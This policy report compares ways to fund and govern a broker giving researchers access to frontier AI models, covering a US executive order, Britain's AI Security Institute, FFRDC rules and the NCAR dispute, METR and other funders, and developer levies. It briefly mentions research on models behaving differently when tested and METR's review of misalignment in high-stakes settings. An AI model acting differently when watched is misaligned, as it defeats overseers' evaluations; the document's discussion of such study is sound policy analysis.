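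Protect Democracy draws an effective contrast with the Hugging Face break-in. On August 26, about six weeks after the break-in, OpenAI published a 37-page report on how its safeguards had failed, and independent evaluators released their analysis the same day. The public therefore learned more about an embarrassing accident at a private company than about the government's procedure for preventing another.

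Earlier in 2026, the US government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A rule based on nationality is awkward for universities because the American professor leading a research group might qualify for access while the foreign doctoral student who wrote the group's code does not.

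No published rule requires trusted partners to have security clearances, but researchers without clearance are at a disadvantage because they cannot see the benchmark unless the agencies choose to share an assessment. They can't check whether the benchmark measures hacking ability well, or explain why their own study poses less risk than the score implies. They also lose time waiting for access. Protect Democracy says developers release new models every few weeks or months, so 30 days of government access followed by an open-ended period for partners could use up much of a model's time at the frontier.

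The order also steers attention towards hacking. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the designation as depending on a model's cyber capabilities, and the order has no equivalent test for biological weapons, discrimination or harm to children. The damage to research on social harms is limited, because anyone can query a model once it is public. But offering early access only for security work gives researchers a reason to describe their projects that way. The university team studying whether models behave differently when tested could probably do so, but a team studying religious bias could not.

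Security officials have a duty to prevent attacks, so it would be proper for them to rank a study of malware above a study of how chatbots affect lonely teenagers. A broker that serves all of science needs someone with the authority to choose the chatbot study.

Early access to a model that finds software flaws is commercially valuable, since a bank that has it can repair its systems while its rivals wait. That makes favouritism in choosing who gets access a concern, though it is hard to prove. Protect Democracy, which is suing the government and so is not a neutral source, argues on its case page, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), that the administration has a history of playing companies off against one another and of retaliating against AI companies over limits on the use of their technology. The Pentagon did designate Anthropic a supply-chain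 risk after the company refused to relax restrictions on military use, and a federal judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action. A developer in Anthropic's position would think carefully before sponsoring research that might annoy the White House.

Large developers may gain even if nobody intends to favour them. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secret rules help the big companies that have read them. Semafor reported that few people had seen the framework. Forlini found that some smaller companies attended the August meeting, so the division between large and small was not absolute. No public evidence shows that any company won a place through influence, but without the names or the criteria, outsiders could not detect such influence and even an honest official could not disprove it.

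### Britain's civilian institute

The UK's AI Security Institute is part of a civilian ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. Ministers said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. They narrowed its remit without moving it into a security agency. The remit is still wider than the hacking test in the American order, but it leaves out some of the same social questions.

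The institute still works closely with security bodies, including the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (part of the Ministry of Defence) and the National Cyber Security Centre (part of GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA). It also set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office. Its staff can therefore get advice from people with classified knowledge while a civilian department runs the institute. This arrangement weakens the claim that a country must choose between expertise and civilian control. However, Britain has no frontier developers as large as the American ones and has not had to decide whether to stop a release.

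The UK AI Security Institute publishes much more than the NSA. Its testing software, Inspect, is free for anyone to use, and in late 2024 it and its American counterpart published the results of their pre-release tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It withholds details that could help an attacker, but outside scientists can still challenge its methods, which they can't do with the NSA's benchmark.

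The institute's civilian status has not guaranteed it access to models. Developers let it test them voluntarily, and in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new ones with it until the US government had tested them. A senior official told Politico this was "because they're American companies". Stan reports that Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1 and said it was working with the US government to reach international partners as soon as possible. The request was for a delay, and securing American systems first is a reasonable aim. But even the institute, which Bloomberg calls the world's best-funded government-backed AI body, lacked access to Anthropic's model, as its director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged.

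## Federally funded research and development centers

A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is a laboratory or institute that a university, non-profit or company runs under a long-term agreement with a US federal agency, its sponsor. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology manages, is a famous example. An FFRDC can see government secrets and companies' trade secrets without belonging to the government or competing with the companies. An access broker needs roughly the same position. But an FFRDC depends heavily on its sponsor, and one sponsor has spent much of 2026 trying to dismantle its own center.

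### The rules and their purpose

The rules for FFRDCs are in Part 35 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which governs federal purchasing. The government rewrote the FAR in plainer language in 2025, and agencies adopted the new text through temporary departures from the old one. Formal rulemaking to make the changes permanent began in June 2026, according to *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026).

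Under *FAR Overhaul*, the government's new text, an agency that wants to create an FFRDC must first check that no existing organisation can meet the need. It must normally publish its plan 90 days ahead, and it needs enough expertise of its own to judge the centre's work. The agency and the centre then make a written agreement for up to five years, renewable for up to five years at a time. Several agencies can share the sponsorship if one takes the lead.

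An FFRDC has access to more information than an ordinary contractor does, and many of the other rules exist because of this access. For example, if a centre inspected two AI developers' training records for the government and could then bid against them for a contract to supply AI tools, neither developer would willingly show it anything again.

| Rule | How it protects neutrality | Where it is weak |
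|---|---|---|
| Special access to government and supplier information | The centre can check claims for itself | Does not oblige a developer to open its model |
| No competing for ordinary federal contracts | The centre cannot use companies' secrets to win business from them | Does not bind the rest of the university or company that runs it |
| No organisational conflicts of interest | The centre has no stake in its findings | Does little about pressure from the sponsor |
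| Agreements of up to five years, with reasonably steady funding | Staff can give unwelcome advice without fearing for next year's budget | Funding must also be "consistent with agency needs" |
| Review before each renewal | A centre that has lost its objectivity can lose its agreement | The sponsor carries out the review |
| Full disclosure to the sponsor | The sponsor can find hidden ties | The sponsor also sees work that may criticise it |

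The renewal review covers whether the sponsor still needs the centre, whether someone else could do the work, and whether the managers control costs. The sponsor must also assess the centre's objectivity and independence, along with its "familiarity with the needs of its sponsor". These qualities can conflict. The head of the sponsoring agency makes the final decision. If the agency withdraws, it must offer other agencies that use the centre the chance to take over the sponsorship. If none does, the centre must close.

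Sponsors have supervised their centres both too loosely and too tightly. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, which favours creating a new FFRDC, acknowledges past concerns that agencies renewed agreements with too little transparency or attention to alternatives, and that centres drifted beyond their original missions. The Department of Energy increased oversight of its FFRDCs after concerns about how it managed them, and then faced complaints about micromanagement. An expert panel convened for a paper by the Institute for Defense Analyses thought the best sponsors set the research objectives and let the laboratory choose the methods. That seems sensible, although the institute runs an FFRDC itself and so has an interest in less supervision from sponsors.

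### A defence centre and a civilian one

Carnegie Mellon University runs the Software Engineering Institute for the Defense Department, its sponsor and main customer. The institute has about 700 staff and an annual budget of about $130 million. Its own employees do applied research intended to give the department new capabilities, and its AI work concentrates on defence.

The National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) in Boulder, Colorado, exists largely to serve people outside the government. The National Science Foundation established it in 1960 to give university scientists facilities they could not afford on their own. The University Corporation for Atmospheric Research (UCAR), a non-profit consortium of 129 universities and colleges, has always run it.

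NCAR's supercomputing centre in Wyoming comes closer to an access broker than anything at the Software Engineering Institute. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Order Granting Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the centre served 3,752 researchers from more than 400 institutions in one year. UCAR spends nearly $30 million a year running the facility and supporting its users, or about $8,000 per researcher. Sixty full-time employees maintain the machines and help visitors run their programs. An AI broker that offered white-box access would need similar staff, because few university teams would know how to run an experiment on a developer's systems without help.

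The Software Engineering Institute has a contract with the Defense Department, while NSF funds NCAR through a cooperative agreement. Under the FAR, agencies use contracts to buy things for the government's own benefit, and grants or cooperative agreements to support research for a wider public purpose. A broker for university researchers would probably get a cooperative agreement, like NCAR.

### Liu's proposal

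In the Federation of American Scientists' October 2026 article on the executive order, Mingyan Liu proposed that the Defense Department designate existing FFRDCs to check the standards the government uses to classify frontier models. Liu suggested the Software Engineering Institute, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. All four have worked on AI and cybersecurity and already have secure buildings and technical staff. Liu accepts that adding an assessor would take time and money but considers this manageable because the Defense Department already has contracts with these centres.

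The centres would give the NSA's secret benchmark the outside check it lacks. The agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the government's programme for authorising cloud services.

Liu also argues that FFRDCs do not rely on developers' money, because their sponsoring agreements restrict outside work. They therefore have no stake in whether the government labels a model as frontier AI. This would be an improvement on assessors who hope for more business from the companies they assess.

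However, the FAR does not itself prohibit a centre from taking a developer's money. It requires each sponsoring agreement to state whether the centre may accept outside work and from whom. *FAR Part 35* (2025), a marked-up comparison of the old and new texts, shows that the old rule listed for-profit organisations among the possible outside funders and the new one omits them. The list only gives examples, so the change may discourage company funding but does not ban it. Carnegie Mellon or MIT could also accept a developer's research grant elsewhere on campus while its FFRDC assessed that developer's model. The general rule on conflicts might cover this, but it would be safer to name such payments in the sponsoring agreement.

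A more serious difficulty is that the centres need to be independent of the government as well as of developers, because Liu wants them to check the government's work. The NSA, which sets the threshold, is part of the Defense Department, which sponsors the centres Liu recommends. Liu counts the centres' existing relationships with the agencies as an advantage. They are an advantage for technical knowledge, but a centre that found the NSA's benchmark unreliable would be criticising part of the department that pays it. The centre might still do so in a classified report, but outsiders could not know how often it disagreed or whether the NSA listened.

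A different sponsor would help with this. The Federation earlier proposed that the Department of Commerce sponsor a National AI Laboratory to study and evaluate models. A small version with dozens of staff might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year, and a full one would be comparable in size to the Software Engineering Institute. The laboratory could pay more than the civil service. AI companies often pay new PhDs twice the usual federal pay cap, and senior researchers five times the cap or more. But recent FFRDCs have taken about 18 months to set up. This one would also promote American AI exports, which would give its sponsor a commercial reason to want American models to do well in its tests.

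### Brokering instead of assessing

Under both proposals, the centre's own employees would run the tests. If a centre arranged access for outside researchers instead, some FFRDC rules would be less useful and others could do harm.

The FAR gives the centre special access so that it can do its sponsor's work, and this access would not automatically extend to a visiting university team. It covers information that the government or its suppliers hold, so a developer that sells nothing to the government has no duty under these rules to provide a model. The broker would still have to negotiate with each developer. Its FFRDC status would help mainly by reassuring developers that it could keep secrets and would not compete with them.

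Full disclosure to the sponsor is ordinary supervision when the sponsor has commissioned the research. It would be riskier for a broker, because the sponsor could see what researchers suspected about a model long before they published. A sponsor such as the Defense Department might learn a hypothesis that a team had worked to keep from the developer. The broker could ask for an agreement that gave the sponsor its financial accounts and selection records but not current proposals, though this might be hard to reconcile with the full-disclosure rule.

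A centre with its own scientists would also have to choose between their projects and outsiders' projects. The FAR bars an FFRDC from competing for ordinary federal contracts, but has no similar rule against competing with visitors for computing time or access to a model. A broker would need to keep its in-house researchers out of selecting projects, or employ only support staff.

All the work an agency places with an FFRDC must fit the centre's purpose, mission or special expertise, so the broker's stated purpose would matter more than usual. A mission limited to cyber defence, for example, would leave it little room to support research on social harms. A broad mission would be somewhat protected from later narrowing, because a sponsor must normally give public notice before changing a centre's basic purpose.

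### The attempt to break up NCAR

The government's treatment of NCAR suggests that these protections are weaker than they look. On December 16, 2025, Russell Vought, director of the White House budget office, announced on social media that NSF "will be breaking up" the center. Neither NCAR nor UCAR had any warning. Less than three years earlier, NSF had renewed UCAR's agreement through 2028, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2026), an advocacy group that opposes the breakup.

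The budget office had been considering a breakup since November. Internal messages mentioned UCAR's diversity programmes and the use of its research to support climate policy. But the announcement came the day after President Trump attacked Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, for refusing to release Tina Peters, a former county clerk serving a state prison sentence for crimes related to the 2020 election. A senior White House official said Coloradans might be better served by a governor who wanted to work with Trump. R. Brooke Jackson, the federal judge who later heard the case, thought the evidence supported an inference that retaliation played at least some part. If so, NCAR suffered for a dispute unrelated to its research, and keeping its work neutral would not have protected it.

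On January 23, 2026, NSF asked scientists for ideas on restructuring NCAR. It also invited proposals for new public or private owners of NCAR's headquarters, the Mesa Laboratory (Boulder Reporting Lab, 2026). Responses were due by March 13, but on February 12 NSF told NCAR that it had decided to transfer the supercomputing centre to another operator. About 2,500 people and organisations responded, and NSF admitted in court that it had not yet properly considered what they wrote.

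NSF's public notice, *Transitioning NCAR-Wyoming Supercomputing Center operations*, described the transfer as consistent with the cooperative agreement. UCAR legally owns the supercomputing centre, but its agreements allow NSF to order a transfer of ownership. The NSF official who signed the February letter also had authority to terminate the cooperative agreement, wholly or in part. A broker that accepted similar terms could lose its secure servers midway through a five-year award.

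The letter did not explain the decision. When UCAR's leaders asked an NSF official for a reason in March, he replied, "Because NSF has said so." The letter barred NCAR and UCAR from commenting publicly on the restructuring without NSF's approval. A sponsor with the same power over a broker could stop it from warning researchers that they were about to lose access.

By then, according to the science magazine Eos, the University of Oklahoma and the government contractor Lynker were among the bidders to manage NCAR, and NSF had asked the University of Wyoming to propose running the supercomputing centre. Replacing an operator can be legitimate, and a sponsor without that power would have little control over waste. But Jackson found nothing in the record showing that NSF had ever been dissatisfied with UCAR's management.

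UCAR sued. The government argued that NSF had made no final decision for a court to review, and pointed out that UCAR was still running the facility. On June 1 Jackson rejected that argument and issued a preliminary injunction, which blocks the transfer while the case continues. He found that NSF had probably acted unlawfully because it gave no reason for its decision and ignored its own consultation.

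All of UCAR's claims relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, a general law that lets courts strike down arbitrary decisions by federal agencies, so the injunction did not depend on NCAR's status as an FFRDC. The same transfer would be much harder to block in court if the agency first gave a plausible reason in writing and waited for public comments.

UCAR, the outside operator, could take its sponsor to court because it is a separate organisation with its own lawyers and 129 member institutions. A government office such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation could hardly have sued the Department of Commerce. This is a good reason for a broker to have an independent operator even when one agency provides all the money.

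Waldman (2026) warned in *A judge said the Trump administration can't dismantle a weather research center* that the damage to UCAR might already be done, and the lawsuit could not undo it. Within four months UCAR lost eight employees from the laboratory that works with the supercomputer, four of whom cited uncertainty about the organisation's future. Three important jobs in the team that helps outside users were vacant, and support for researchers had become much worse.

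The injunction protects only the supercomputing centre, as UCAR (2026) noted on the day of the ruling. The administration's wider plan included closing the Mesa Laboratory and moving two research aircraft to other agencies. On August 20 the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, filed a separate lawsuit to stop the closure of NCAR. The group argues that the administration has no authority to close NCAR, according to *Lawsuit challenges Trump effort to quash climate research* (Clark, 2026). It and the Union of Concerned Scientists have also sued NSF and the White House for withholding records of how they planned the breakup.

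## Philanthropic and voluntary company funding

A broker could avoid NCAR's dependence on a single government agency by raising money from foundations, developers or both. METR, a non-profit evaluator, relies mainly on donations and takes no money from frontier developers. The AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project pay outside scientists to do research. The AI Safety Fund combines money from developers and foundations, and the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs, adds public money to that mix. None of the three arranges deep access to frontier models for university teams.

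| | METR | AI Safety Fund | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | $13.6 million income in 2024 | More than $10 million since October 2023 | More than £27 million in its first round |
| Payers | Foundations, individuals, pooled funds, some public bodies | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and four philanthropic donors | Public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia; four companies; charities and private funders |
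| Who chooses the work | METR, within what donors will support | An outside administrator until 2025, now the developers' association | UK AISI, with expert reviewers |
| Non-cash help | Free tokens and model access | None described | Cloud computing and API credits |
| Payers' influence | Donors can favour a subject; developers may redact some reports | The companies' own association manages the money | OpenAI says it has none over selection |

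### METR's donors and free tokens

METR spent $8.2 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's summary of its tax return (*Model Evaluation And Threat Research*). About half went to pay, since METR competes with developers for staff. METR wanted roughly $5 million for each of its three main lines of work in 2026, according to its *Progress Report* (2025).

METR lists its donors but not the amounts they gave. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organisation TED. Other donors include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and UK AISI. A contract with the European AI Office brings in a small part of its income.

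METR has tightened its rule on gifts from developers' staff. In an earlier fundraising post, its founder, Beth Barnes, said METR was open to such gifts if none came from senior decision-makers and they made up less than half its funding. According to METR's *Why donate?*, it now refuses any donation made or directed by a frontier company's employee. METR does take money from pooled funds, and the rule does not obviously cover an employee's gift to a fund whose managers then choose METR.

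Developers still supply METR with free tokens, the units of text that models process and developers charge for. Barnes listed free model access among METR's conflicting incentives, and said several developers provided it for research even when METR was not evaluating anything for them. The newsletter writer SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that an organisation which refuses cash but accepts tokens worth millions of dollars is not independent. METR could in principle hire fewer people and buy tokens for released models with donors' money, but developers could still refuse to sell it access to unreleased ones.

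Donors can influence what METR studies. The Audacious grant paid for tests of whether AI systems can act autonomously, while the research institute RAND worked in parallel on misuse, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). Smaller gifts through the platform Every.org are unrestricted. METR describes no role for donors in its findings. METR (2026) said it sorts non-public information, including details of its funding and its dealings with developers, into six confidentiality levels and restricts access to the strictest level even within the organization.

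Developers have had more formal power over METR's reports than donors have. For a short review in October 2026, Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the text. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) reported that the company redacted nothing and that METR changed none of its conclusions.

### How the AI Safety Fund lost its outside administrator

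Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, which launched the AI Safety Fund in October 2023. The four companies contributed to the fund along with Schmidt Sciences, the Packard and Patrick J. McGovern foundations, and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The Forum does not say how much each gave.

The Meridian Institute, an outside organization, initially administered the fund with advice from a committee that included independent experts, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* called Meridian the fund's "independent administrator" when the first grants were made in April 2024. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum has managed the fund directly since then, according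 to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*.

The companies' association therefore now manages money for research that may test the companies' models. Nothing suggests that the developers forced Meridian out, and the Forum may still take outside advice on applications. But the founders could have prevented the problem by naming a second independent administrator in advance, and a broker's charter should name one.

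The fund has always supported work close to the companies' needs. At launch, it focused mainly on new ways to test models for dangerous capabilities. The Forum announced more grantees in December 2025 and plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks. A scientist who suspects that the standard safety tests are unreliable might still win a grant, but would have to apply to an association whose members rely on those tests.

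### The Alignment Project

UK AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million to study how to make AI systems do what people intend. OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined in early 2026 and raised the total to £27 million. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total and enough for roughly twelve average-sized projects.

According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, more than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute assessed them all and shortlisted 101. Its staff helped the shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets, and then expert reviewers and a moderation board judged the full proposals. Sixty projects received funding, about one application in thirteen. This process keeps selection further from developers than the AI Safety Fund now does, but the institute's own view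 of what the field needs probably has a strong influence on which projects are funded, since its staff drew up the shortlist and coached the applicants on it.

OpenAI joined too late to influence the call for proposals. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the grant does not affect the selection process and pays for additional projects that reviewers had already vetted. A broker could do the same by asking companies for money only after it has ranked the proposals. OpenAI might still influence a later round by deciding whether to pay again. Partners may also have a smaller chance to influence selection, because the UK government's *The Alignment Project* says they may consider funding projects above the usual £1 million, and they would presumably have to read those proposals first.

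Researchers can also get computing resources. At the launch, digit.fyi reported that up to £5 million in cloud credits would be available, and UK AISI also offers API credits. Neither type of credit lets researchers examine a closed model's internals.

### What donors can do that others can't

Philanthropists can pay for work before a government agrees that there is a problem. Coefficient Giving, an American grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, began funding AI safety in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a student side project that grew into MATS, a training programme that now takes around 100 people at a time. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that a detailed call for proposals and a quicker approval process helped raise its spending on technical AI safety from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. A legislature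 would struggle to increase funding that quickly, and recent FFRDCs took about 18 months to set up.

Donors can also fund research whose findings AI companies may dislike. METR used donations for a randomised trial which found that experienced programmers overestimate how much AI tools help them. A company that sells coding tools would have little reason to pay for that study, and a ministry hoping for growth from AI might also be reluctant to fund it.

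Charitable money also crosses borders easily. METR advises the European AI Office, works with UK AISI and belongs to a consortium run by the US standards agency NIST, so the three governments can use its methods without agreeing on a joint budget. The Alignment Project supports teams at Yale, MIT and Stanford, although the US government does not help fund it. A foundation could also keep a broker open between public awards if it was willing to pay for staff and servers as well as research.

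### A few large donors

Coefficient's spending on technical AI safety in 2025 was more than four times the Alignment Project's first round and roughly fifteen times the original size of the AI Safety Fund. About 80% of the money Coefficient directed to all causes that year came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Other donors supplied just over $200 million of the total, which was just over $1 billion.

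The smaller donors overlap too. Schmidt Sciences supports METR, the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project, and the Packard Foundation supports the first two. A broker with a dozen funders might find that several follow the same advisers and change their minds at the same time.

Funders can change their priorities without any dispute over findings. Coefficient warned in March 2026 that its AI giving might not grow much that year, partly because it wanted to spend staff time creating new organisations. UK AISI said in early 2026 that applications for the next round of the Alignment Project would open that summer. However, UK AISI's programme page, *The Alignment Project*, says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants. A research group that had planned its hiring around the second round would need other funding.

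### When a 40% payer leaves

Suppose, with invented figures, that a voluntary broker spends £10 million a year and its largest funder supplies £4 million of that. Staff, security and servers cost £3 million. The remaining £7 million goes to researchers, including £4 million for projects that have already started.

If the payer leaves without notice, income falls by 40% to £6 million. The broker still needs £3 million for staff and servers, so its research money falls by 57% to £3 million. That isn't enough to pay for the projects it has already started, let alone new ones.

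A reserve of £6 million would cover the £4 million annual gap for 18 months. If the payer had signed a pledge with two years left to run, the broker could spend normally for those two years while it looked for a replacement. With both, it would have three and a half years. The reserve also helps before any payer leaves, because the director can risk publishing something a payer dislikes if the broker could continue without that payer's money.

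The pledge works only if the payer must honour it even after an unwelcome finding. A condition as broad as the one that let Omidyar withhold its whole grant from Social Science One would make the income uncertain again, even if the condition was reasonable. Pledges should also end in different years so that the broker never has to renew them all at once.

METR had net assets of $5.4 million at the end of 2024. If it had then lost donors who covered 40% of that year's spending, those assets would have filled the gap for about 20 months. If it lost 40% of the roughly $15 million it wanted for 2026, the same assets would fill the gap for less than 11 months, though METR may have saved more since 2024.

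### The effective-altruism criticism

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers. Many of its followers prioritize preventing an AI catastrophe, and some became early donors to AI safety groups. The movement became a political target in Washington in September 2026, days after Anthropic's chief executive suggested METR as an embedded evaluator.

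*This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reported attacks on effective altruism by senior figures in the Trump administration, and *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described the administration as casting effective altruists as the enemy. Critics called the attacks a distraction from growing public concern about AI, according to *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026).

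Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) described METR as Anthropic's favoured evaluator and objected to the METR chief executive's support for open borders. It also objected to METR's work with RAND, which gets more than half its money from the federal government. By that standard, public funding would not have protected METR from the criticism.

The most serious charge concerns donors' shares in AI companies. In a social media post, Kevin Bass (2026) said Good Ventures held more than $7.7 billion of Anthropic stock, up from $500 million early in 2025, and called for a congressional investigation. Bass argued that METR's funders would suffer if Anthropic failed and that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll". METR says it has never accepted money from AI companies. Its list of donors includes neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient, although the list is incomplete.

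Gyges makes a more careful case, noting that Coefficient's main funders are investors in Anthropic and that Coefficient once supported the Alignment Research Center, from which METR split off. Gyges also says METR received $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient had funded, but admits having no proof that the money was meant for METR from the start. If this is right, a rise in Anthropic's shares could eventually mean larger grants for METR. This financial interest is real, but remote compared with Anthropic's power to end METR's access.

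Bak-Coleman, a researcher who studies these networks, expects defenders to answer that some billionaires have moved their stakes into charities. Such a transfer answers the charge of personal profit, but a foundation that keeps the shares still has more to give away when the company does well. A broker should therefore publish its large donors' holdings in AI companies as well as their names. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticizes AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's independence standard, to which METR staff contributed, for letting donors hold undisclosed stakes.

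### Shared backgrounds and altered findings

Much of the published evidence against METR shows that its staff and donors know people at the companies. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Ajeya Cotra left Coefficient in 2025 and works at METR, which has also hired from developers.

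METR told Curi that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the OpenAI board after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials replied that the pool of experts is small. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

These replies do not settle whether outsiders should trust the results. METR considers something a conflict of interest if it would make a reasonable person who knew the full details trust an assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, thinks many people would, and asks how they would react if oil companies' investors funded the groups that inspected those companies.

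Current financial interests deserve more weight than old friendships. Bak-Coleman points out that one evaluator on METR's November assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job. Under AEF-1's checklist, an organization reports only whether its staff currently work for the developer, so METR could correctly answer no. The journal *PNAS* counts competing interests from the previous 48 months. A broker could adopt that rule and also bar staff from assessing a developer while they are negotiating for a job there.

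None of this shows that a donor or a friend changed a finding. METR's published record suggests that it is independent of Anthropic. It rejected the company's evidence in May and said in November that the company's models might already have crossed a warning threshold. The record is weaker evidence of independence from METR's donors, since a donor who fears an AI catastrophe might welcome both findings.

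The accusations also imply opposite biases, since donors with Anthropic shares would presumably want METR to be lenient, while donors who worry about AI would want it to be severe. Bass reconciles the two by arguing that alarm promotes Anthropic's models and may bring regulation that suits the company. On that theory, no report could clear METR, because critical findings would count against it as much as favourable ones.

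Donor influence over the choice of subject is more plausible. METR studies whether people could lose control of AI, the risk that many donors in this field worry about most. A team studying religious bias in chatbots would need different donors, even if its methods were sound.

A second team with different donors would be the best check on METR's findings, but Anthropic's redactions rule out such a check for the November assessment. The chair of a committee of British MPs wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. On December 4, Pip White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused to supply the unredacted report but accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work.

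## Fees and levies on developers

A levy would keep a broker from losing its largest funder, because developers could not stop paying when they disliked a finding. Two recent proposals would raise money from developers for outside assessments of their models, but neither would require developers to pay. A broker for university research would have the same difficulty taking companies' money without letting them choose who studies them.

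The collapse of the American energy company Enron is the usual warning about letting companies pay their own auditors. Enron was once the fifth-largest company in the US, according to Thomson Reuters' *Former Board Members Speak Out Against Legislative Effort to Eliminate PCAOB*, and its bankruptcy in December 2001 was the largest the country had seen. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had let it manipulate its accounts. In 2000, Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and about $27 million for other work, much of it consulting. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, argue that Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it did not want to upset a valuable client.

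### Two proposals for AI

Koivula and Tlaie want frontier developers to pay into a common AI Assessment Fund run by an independent non-profit. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, so no developer could reward a lenient one. The Frontier Model Forum would bring the founding members together and provide the first money. Koivula and Tlaie based the independent management on how the Meridian Institute had run the AI Safety Fund.

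The fund would set minimum standards for assessors, give them a protected way to report interference, and rotate them so that none worked with the same developer for too long. Koivula and Tlaie compare this to the rules for companies listed in Britain, which must invite bids for their audit at least every ten years and change auditors after twenty. An AI fund would need much shorter periods, because few frontier developers are twenty years old.

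Koivula and Tlaie's historical model is TÜV, the German system of technical inspection. It began when more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers after one exploded at a brewery in 1865. They had a strong reason to keep paying, because an explosion would wreck their own property. An AI developer would bear only part of the harm from a dangerous model, so its support is less dependable. Koivula and Tlaie accept that the incentives won't align without strong liability laws.

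In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, September 2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh proposed a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards and oversee them. Developers that opted in would pay fees, and the clearinghouse would assign an accredited auditor to each audit. Garcia and Siegel Singh want Congress to give a federal body this role over private auditors partly because recent Supreme Court rulings have weakened the independence of federal agencies.

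Like the AI Assessment Fund, the clearinghouse would separate choosing an auditor from paying for one. The clearinghouse would also add accreditation by a public body, which should make it harder for developers to set up a friendly auditor of their own. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by fathomai, supports a rival model in which licensed verifiers would compete for the work.

The main weakness of the clearinghouse plan is that membership is voluntary. A developer with poor safeguards has the most to lose from an auditor it can't choose, so it is the least likely to join. A member could also leave after a bad report. The government could discourage leaving by buying AI services only from members, but then the fee would start to resemble a levy. Accreditation also carries a risk, because a developer could use an accredited auditor's mild report to defend itself in court. The Center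 for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built system could protect AI companies more than people.

### What 0.05% would raise

Koivula and Tlaie took $19 billion to $100 billion as the range of top companies' capital spending in 2025. Under their formula, a company that spends $19 billion pays $19 billion × 0.0005 = $9.5 million a year, and one that spends $100 billion pays $50 million. They noted that large American companies pay similar amounts for financial audits. If the six companies that signed the White House accord all paid within this range, the fund would collect between $57 million and $300 million a year. The lower figure is nearly four times what METR wanted for 2026.

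Spending has since risen well beyond that range. Early in 2026, Alphabet, Google's parent company, forecast capital spending of $175 billion to $185 billion for the year, and Meta forecast $115 billion to $135 billion. At 0.05%, Alphabet would pay about $88 million to $93 million and Meta about $58 million to $68 million. These are upper limits, because the formula covers only spending on general-purpose AI, and both companies also build data centres for other purposes. Someone would have to decide how much of the spending on a building used for both search and AI training counts, using figures supplied by the company's own accountants.

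Capital spending is also a poor measure of who develops frontier models. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing from other companies, so the cost of the data centres appears in their suppliers' accounts. Three invented companies that must raise $100 million between them illustrate the effect. The cloud company has $180 billion of capital spending, $20 billion of AI revenue and half of the computing used for training. The corresponding figures are $16 billion, $28 billion and 45% for the AI specialist, which rents its computers, and $4 billion, $2 billion and 5% for the small laboratory.

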